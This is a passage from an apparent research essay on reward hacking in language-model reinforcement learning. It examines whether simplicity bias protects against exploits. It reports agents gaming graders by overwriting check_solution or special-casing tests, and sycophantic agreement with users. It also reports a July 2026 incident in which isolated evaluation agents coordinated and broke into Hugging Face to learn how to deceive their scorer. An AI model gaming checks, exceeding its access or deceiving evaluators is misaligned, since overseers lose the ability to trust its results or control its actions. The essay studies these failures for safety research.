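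*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model that also tried to retrieve published fixes without being told to. The developers blocked these attempts throughout supervised training and reinforcement learning, so the model never earned reward for them. When they lifted the block after training, the model's score fell slightly. They suggest that the model had never practised the shortcut and used it less effectively than ordinary problem-solving. In this case the idea came from reasoning or from habit formed in pretraining, but without reward it didn't become a reliable exploit.

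The *Maco-RL* (2026) paper reports a simpler version of the same problem. During training and evaluation, models recovered the required code from project history or from spare copies elsewhere in the task's files. The developers then removed the copies. Random commands would rarely find a copy and put it in the right place, but programmers routinely search a project for existing code. The base rate of this behavior may therefore have been substantial from the start, although the paper's account of the incidents doesn't include a starting figure.

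### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined more than a thousand records of what the agents did and wrote. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

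Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They began reasoning about the program that would score them and worked together to find a general way to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, but OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

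The agents carried out this search by reasoning in context, with the help of what they learned from one another. Rewards did not guide them, because the obstacle they were trying to get around existed only in their reasoning, and their parameters did not change during the evaluation. An estimate based on isolated agents attempting solvable tasks would have missed both the impossible tasks that prompted the search and the communication that sustained it.

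METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's technical report says that during earlier training, agents had sometimes earned reward by using off-limits parts of their computing environment. It also says that such probing became more frequent over one training run that contributed to the main model involved. Blocked or faulty tasks often prompted the probing, as they did in the evaluation. The 22% of evaluation tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

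Training therefore probably strengthened a general tendency to look for ways around obstacles, which the agents then applied to a new obstacle through reasoning. OpenAI has not published a comparison run without the mistaken rewards, so it is unknown how much training contributed. In the formula at the start of this section, rewards on many different tasks can raise r, the share of attempts in which the agent reasons about the grader. The policy can then find an exploit that training never rewarded.

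## Which parts of the supervised evidence carry over to reinforcement learning

Once the grader has rewarded a few exploits, the network generalises from them. Each update changes parameters that affect every exercise, and the rewarded programs don't determine what the policy will do on exercises it has not yet tried. Evidence about how networks generalise from fixed data may therefore apply here, even if it can't be used to predict which exploits will enter the data.

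### Reinforcement learning as imitation

Belrose and Pope make the broadest claim for transfer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they write that virtually all AIs, including those trained by reinforcement learning, learn to mimic some distribution of training data. On this view, we should predict what an AI will do by studying the behaviour in its data and how networks generalise from data.

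A footnote supports this with three comparisons. The first is the link between the KL penalty and Bayesian inference described earlier. The second is that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus is Bayesian inference from a prior that treats all actions as equally likely. The third is that without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, a method such as REINFORCE (the plain policy gradient) is a "generalized" form of imitation that copies above-average attempts and avoids below-average ones.

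The algebra behind the last comparison is sound. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for an exercise, four pass, and the company trains it to reproduce those four. An engineer who saw only the four programs and the resulting update couldn't tell whether this was supervised learning or reinforcement learning by rejection sampling. Whatever leads a network to learn one rule rather than another from those programs should therefore work the same way in both.

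In the coding task, the model imitates whichever of its own programs passed the grader. If one of the four passing programs replaces `check_solution`, a quarter of the training data consists of exploits.

The Bayesian comparison has a similar gap, because its prior is the starting model, not the distribution that random weights produce.

| | Supervised learning from random weights | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
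|---|---|---|
| What the prior covers | Functions from exercises to programs | Programs the model might write |
| Source of the prior | Share of weight settings that compute each function | The starting model's probabilities |
| Evidence | Fixed examples | The grader's scores |
| Effect on replacing check_solution | The checked solutions rule it out | A pass makes it more likely |

An ideal policy under an entropy bonus gives equal probability to all programs that earn the same reward, so the exploits' share of its output equals their share of all passing programs. Counting programs would then correctly predict the result of training, although Belrose and Pope reject this method. Real runs are far from this ideal because the bonus is usually small and the policy samples only a tiny fraction of the possible programs.

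### A preference for staying close

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned language models and robot-control models on new tasks, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it.

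A preference for small changes to the starting model resembles Occam's razor, with closeness to that model in place of simplicity. If the starting model shows a behaviour with probability p, making that behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p). Apart from the units, this is the earlier measure of description length under the model, so the same pattern follows. The preference favours honesty on exercises the model can already solve, and the exploit on exercises it has almost no chance of solving honestly.

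Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, describe a similar effect, which they call "simplicity bias". They model reasoning as a path through a branching tree. A path is easy if the starting model assigns high probability to every step, and hard if at least one step is improbable. They prove that several common methods, including GRPO without a KL penalty, eventually push the probability of hard paths towards zero, because the easy paths solve most problems and so receive larger advantages.

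A rare exploit is a hard path in this sense, so the theorem describes a way that rewarding honest solutions could suppress it. Bu and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty, or leaving out easy problems, helps preserve hard paths. They want to preserve rare correct reasoning, but a faulty grader rewards rare exploits in the same way, so the same measures would presumably preserve exploits too. The LeetCode experiment with overwritten tests also left out problems that the model always solved. Bu and colleagues warn against applying their simplified model directly to large language models.

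In both papers, the favoured solution is the one that the starting model already finds probable. Neither result implies a preference for short functions.

### Imitating people

The case for imitation is stronger when the data come from people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a poor imitation and easy to distinguish from a human.

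Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing a goal of its own. One answer concerns a hypothetical part of the model that decides what to pay attention to, with the aim of predicting a person's next action. This part might come to treat its choices as affecting only the calculation of that prediction, or as also affecting the outside world through the computer it runs on. Both views fit its experience, because its past choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would hold the first view because that view is much simpler.

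This answer depends on the simpler view fitting the data equally well, a condition that doesn't hold in reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The company runs the policy's programs, and the reward depends on what they do, so a policy that treats its output as able to change the tests can earn rewards that a policy without this idea would miss. A preference for simplicity therefore can't be relied on to select the simpler view.

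Cohen and Hutter limit their defence to imitation and say that other types of AI deserve concern. Their argument also covers only acts that people don't perform. Programmers sometimes write code that recognises a test and returns the expected value, and a good imitator of programmers would do so about as often.

Another argument for supervised training is that its loss leaves little to exploit, because a short program computes it by comparing the model's output with a stored label. A supervised model also doesn't explore, so it can't stumble on an error in that program. It could still try to manipulate its loss if it had somehow learned to pursue a low loss as a goal, but it would have to find an exploit through its own reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure can also find the exploit by trial and error.

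Some critics of the counting argument limit their optimism in a similar way. They consider scheming implausible in a model trained mostly on text, with a little reinforcement learning from human ratings, but they explicitly exclude training intended to make a model act autonomously. Long reinforcement learning runs on software tasks are much closer to the kind of training they exclude.

### Where simplicity bias should still act

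These arguments concern two stages of learning. In the first, exploration and reward determine which programs enter the data. We can't learn much about this stage from the supervised experiments, because people chose the data for them. In the second, the network generalises from the programs it receives. This stage uses the same kinds of network and the same gradient descent as the supervised experiments, so the biases found in supervised learning should reappear.

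Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. In one task, each prompt was a rating out of ten followed by the start of a film review. The model earned reward for continuing in a positive tone if the rating was above six and in a negative tone otherwise. In the basic version of the training data, the word "review" followed every rating above six and no others, so the model could earn full reward by using either the number or the word. The researchers then tested it on prompts where the two cues disagreed.

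They repeated this with other pairs of cues and measured how easily the starting model could detect each one. They trained a classifier to recognise the cue and counted the bits needed to transmit the correct labels using that classifier, with fewer bits meaning the cue was easier to detect. The easier the intended cue was to detect relative to the misleading one, the more the trained policy relied on the intended cue.

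Adding prompts that contained only the misleading cue could correct the policy, but the amount required varied by task. The task with the easiest intended cue needed none. These prompts had to make up 1% of the training prompts in a task involving the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the ratings task, and 50% in a task based on counting spaces. In 2021, Charles Lovering and colleagues had found that the same two influences, ease of detection and amount of contrary evidence, applied in supervised fine-tuning.

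The match was imperfect. On prompts with only the intended cue, results varied by task. In the space-counting task, heavy use of corrective prompts also sharply reduced reward on prompts with both cues, and this drop was much larger than the errors Lovering and colleagues had seen. Cruz and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning more easily gets stuck on a poor policy, such as writing negative text every time. They discarded runs that failed to learn the basic task.

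Similar shortcuts can form in models that call tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code helps. In each run, they attached an irrelevant cue to one kind of question. After training, they attached the same cue to the other kind and counted unnecessary tool calls.

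One cue was a label that looked like a reference to a web index. After training on factual questions with this label, the model ran a search on 40.1% of school maths problems that carried the label and 0.9% of the same problems without it. On harder maths problems, the difference was about 20 percentage points. Cues that suggested programming, attached to maths problems during training, had no comparable effect on factual questions.

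Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model had learned. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in 30 steps, while its accuracy in mathematics barely changed, so only searching became a reliable source of reward. The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues attached to the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, although they were as frequent in the data as the search-related cues had been. As with GPT-2, a feature seems to count as simple if the pretrained model readily uses it.

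Changing the reward could override this tendency. When Yang and colleagues subtracted half a point for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the effect of the cue almost disappeared. The original reward had not reduced the effect because a model can run a useless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then let them choose between pairs of other objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, in line with earlier work on the biases of image-recognition networks.

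Most of the agents trained on one object and then on a second. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. By contrast, Bayes' rule, as applied earlier to functions and fixed data, gives the same answer regardless of the order of the examples. A policy that has already been trained with a faulty grader may therefore learn something different from its next task than a policy that has not, even if both get the same data from then on.

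### Networks built for simplicity

Developers can also strengthen simplicity bias deliberately. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) did this with a network designed for tasks such as making a simulated humanoid walk. They measured the bias by feeding a grid of inputs to untrained networks and recording how rapidly the outputs varied. Networks whose outputs varied slowly got a higher simplicity score.

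The architectures with higher scores also learned better policies. On a set of difficult tasks, adding one component to a standard network raised the average return by 50 points, adding another raised it by 150, and the full design, SimBa, raised it by 550. As the networks grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, the standard design got worse and SimBa improved. Across 51 tasks, SimBa matched or beat the best existing methods of its type.

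A stronger bias towards simple functions can go along with better reinforcement learning, as it often does in supervised learning. But the evidence doesn't show that simplicity is the cause, because the same components also keep the scale of signals inside the network steady. The gains from greater size came mainly from enlarging the critic, the network that predicts future reward, while enlarging the network that chooses actions helped little. Predicting rewards is close to an ordinary supervised problem, and GRPO doesn't use a critic.

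Lee and colleagues measured simplicity before training because, they explain, trained networks are hard to compare when the data keep changing. Their results therefore don't show whether the final policies were simple. They measured success by the reward the policies earned, so a policy that exploits a faulty reward would also count as successful.

### From chopping every tree to sparing some

An agent can learn a simple rule first and later replace it. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* discusses an experiment in which an agent in a small grid world earns reward for chopping trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best strategy is to keep seven or eight standing. In 256 runs, the agents typically began by chopping trees no matter how few remained, but later chopped only when more than six were left.

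The agent moved away from the simple rule because of data its own behaviour generated. An agent that chops every tree soon has very few left, and can then learn how scarcity affects its reward. A preference for simple rules may have influenced which rule it learned first, but over a long run the difference in reward determined which rule it ended up with.

The same could happen with exploits. Suppose a policy has learned to replace check_solution on every exercise, and the company then starts to penalise the replacements it detects. A policy that replaces the function only where detection is unlikely would get more reward. Simplicity bias might delay this behaviour because its rule is more complicated, but would not prevent it indefinitely if the policy keeps sampling it and the grader keeps rewarding it.

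The post also describes CoinRun, a game in which an agent crosses an obstacle course to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the end and ignored the coin. The post offers the guess that training selects simpler goals because they constrain fewer parameters and so occupy a larger volume of parameter space, and it proposes experiments to test this. If this is right, the bias toward simplicity led to the wrong goal here, because "go to the end" is simpler than any goal that mentions the coin.

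### One wrong answer for 64 problems

According to recent work that Thaman summarises, whether an agent chooses an honest strategy or an exploit depends on how complex each one is and how well the agent can search. Once the agent has found an exploit, the exploit spreads more easily if it is simple.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses a task in which a policy multiplies two numbers between 2 and 9. The 64 problems have 31 different answers, and no answer is right for more than four problems. If a faulty grader also accepted 99 every time, a policy could exploit it by always answering 99, without learning the multiplication table. The paper measures how coherent responses are across problems and finds almost no coherence for correct answers (+0.03), while an answer that the grader accepts on every problem is coherent.

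A network that shares parameters across the 64 problems can discover 99 on one and apply it to the rest, whereas a policy with separate parameters for each problem would have to discover it 64 times. The cross-prompt effect that Deng and colleagues built into their simulator works like the shared network. The Countdown-Code models also hacked tasks that needed a different method, which Khalifa and colleagues describe as generalising a disposition to exploit rather than a technique.

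*Wrong the Same Way* reports that sharing between prompts can suppress hacking as well as amplify it. To see how suppression could arise, suppose half of the company's exercises have the faulty grader and half have a secure one. In a group of 16 programs on an exercise with the faulty grader, where only the exploit passes, the exploit's advantage is +3.9. In a group of 16 on a secure exercise, where the exploit fails and the 15 honest programs pass, its advantage is −3.9. If the network learns replacing check_solution as a single habit, and these two kinds of group occur equally often, the updates roughly cancel.

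To benefit from the exploit, the policy would then have to learn which exercises have the faulty grader. That rule is more complicated than replacing the function everywhere, so simplicity bias would slow the policy's learning. In this case the bias does protect the company, but only if training includes secure exercises that the model can often solve. If all 16 programs fail on a secure exercise, every advantage is zero, and training does not penalize the exploit.

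### Honest answers with reasoning about hacks

The network also generalises from the reasoning in its data, which can undo the benefit of removing exploits. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding exercises in which one visible test case was wrong, so a program could pass it only by treating its input as a special case. They urged the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its answers.

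The researchers then discarded every answer that special-cased a test and checked the rest with a language model and by hand. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers without the instructions that had urged it to hack. The model hacked more often on new exercises of the same kind than it had before fine-tuning. When they trained it on honest answers and kept the instructions, it hacked less.

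The reasoning in the honest answers may explain this. Every final program was honest, but half of the answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Training without the instructions taught the model to reason this way unprompted. The honest programs also had an effect, since the same data reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often from the start. Training with the instructions in place reduced it more.

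This result came from supervised learning on fixed examples, so even in that setting, training on data with no exploits can make exploits more common. The protective argument holds only if the data contain neither exploits nor reasoning that leads towards them. The second condition is harder to meet in reinforcement learning, because the update strengthens the reasoning in a rewarded rollout as well as the program. This may help explain why hacking rose in the LeetCode experiment even when a perfect detector removed every successful hack.

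The researchers doubt that the mechanism explains why leading models hack today. They tested only one kind of coding exercise. The effect also depended on training with different instructions from those used to write the answers, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not do.

### When the honest solution wins

Simplicity bias may also help the designers when the grader is flawed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that feedback can be accurate enough that the intended behaviour is the simplest way to fit it. The network would then learn that behaviour without learning the grader's mistakes, just as a smooth curve fitted to noisy measurements follows the trend without passing through every point.

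In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels written by weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weak models' errors without seeing the correct labels. They did even better after unsupervised training on material related to the task, which presumably made the intended concept easier to pick out. An honest solution that a pretrained model already understands well could likewise be easier for it to pick out than an exploit.

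How far this hope extends to reinforcement learning depends on how often the policy succeeds honestly. If the model often solves an exercise, a rare exploit makes up a tiny share of the passing programs, as in the earlier calculation with the KL penalty, and a network could easily treat it as noise. If the model never solves the exercise, every passing program is an exploit, so the model can learn the honest method only from other exercises, and the update on this one makes that method less likely. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the strong model's behaviour did not affect which errors appeared in its training data, whereas a policy that starts to exploit a grader produces more of the misleading errors it is trained on.

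Harris and colleagues accept that some errors are systematic, so that a simple but undesirable rule fits the feedback well. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and a variable bonus between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing. If the user was right, it received the larger of 1 and the bonus for agreeing, and nothing for disagreeing.

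If the bonus is spread evenly over its range, a model that checks every sum earns exactly the same average reward as one that always agrees. Any model of this size can add two digits, but with no extra reward for changing its policy, the model behaved almost the same after training as before. It wrongly accepted the user's answer in 47.9% of cases after training, compared with 47.4% before, and its accuracy was about 52%.

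The researchers then added a line to each training prompt stating how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they told the model that its evaluator could not be swayed, a setting absent from training. Wrong agreement fell to 21.6% on average and accuracy rose to 74%. The model learned to adjust to the evaluator in six of the nine training runs, but kept agreeing with the user in the other three.
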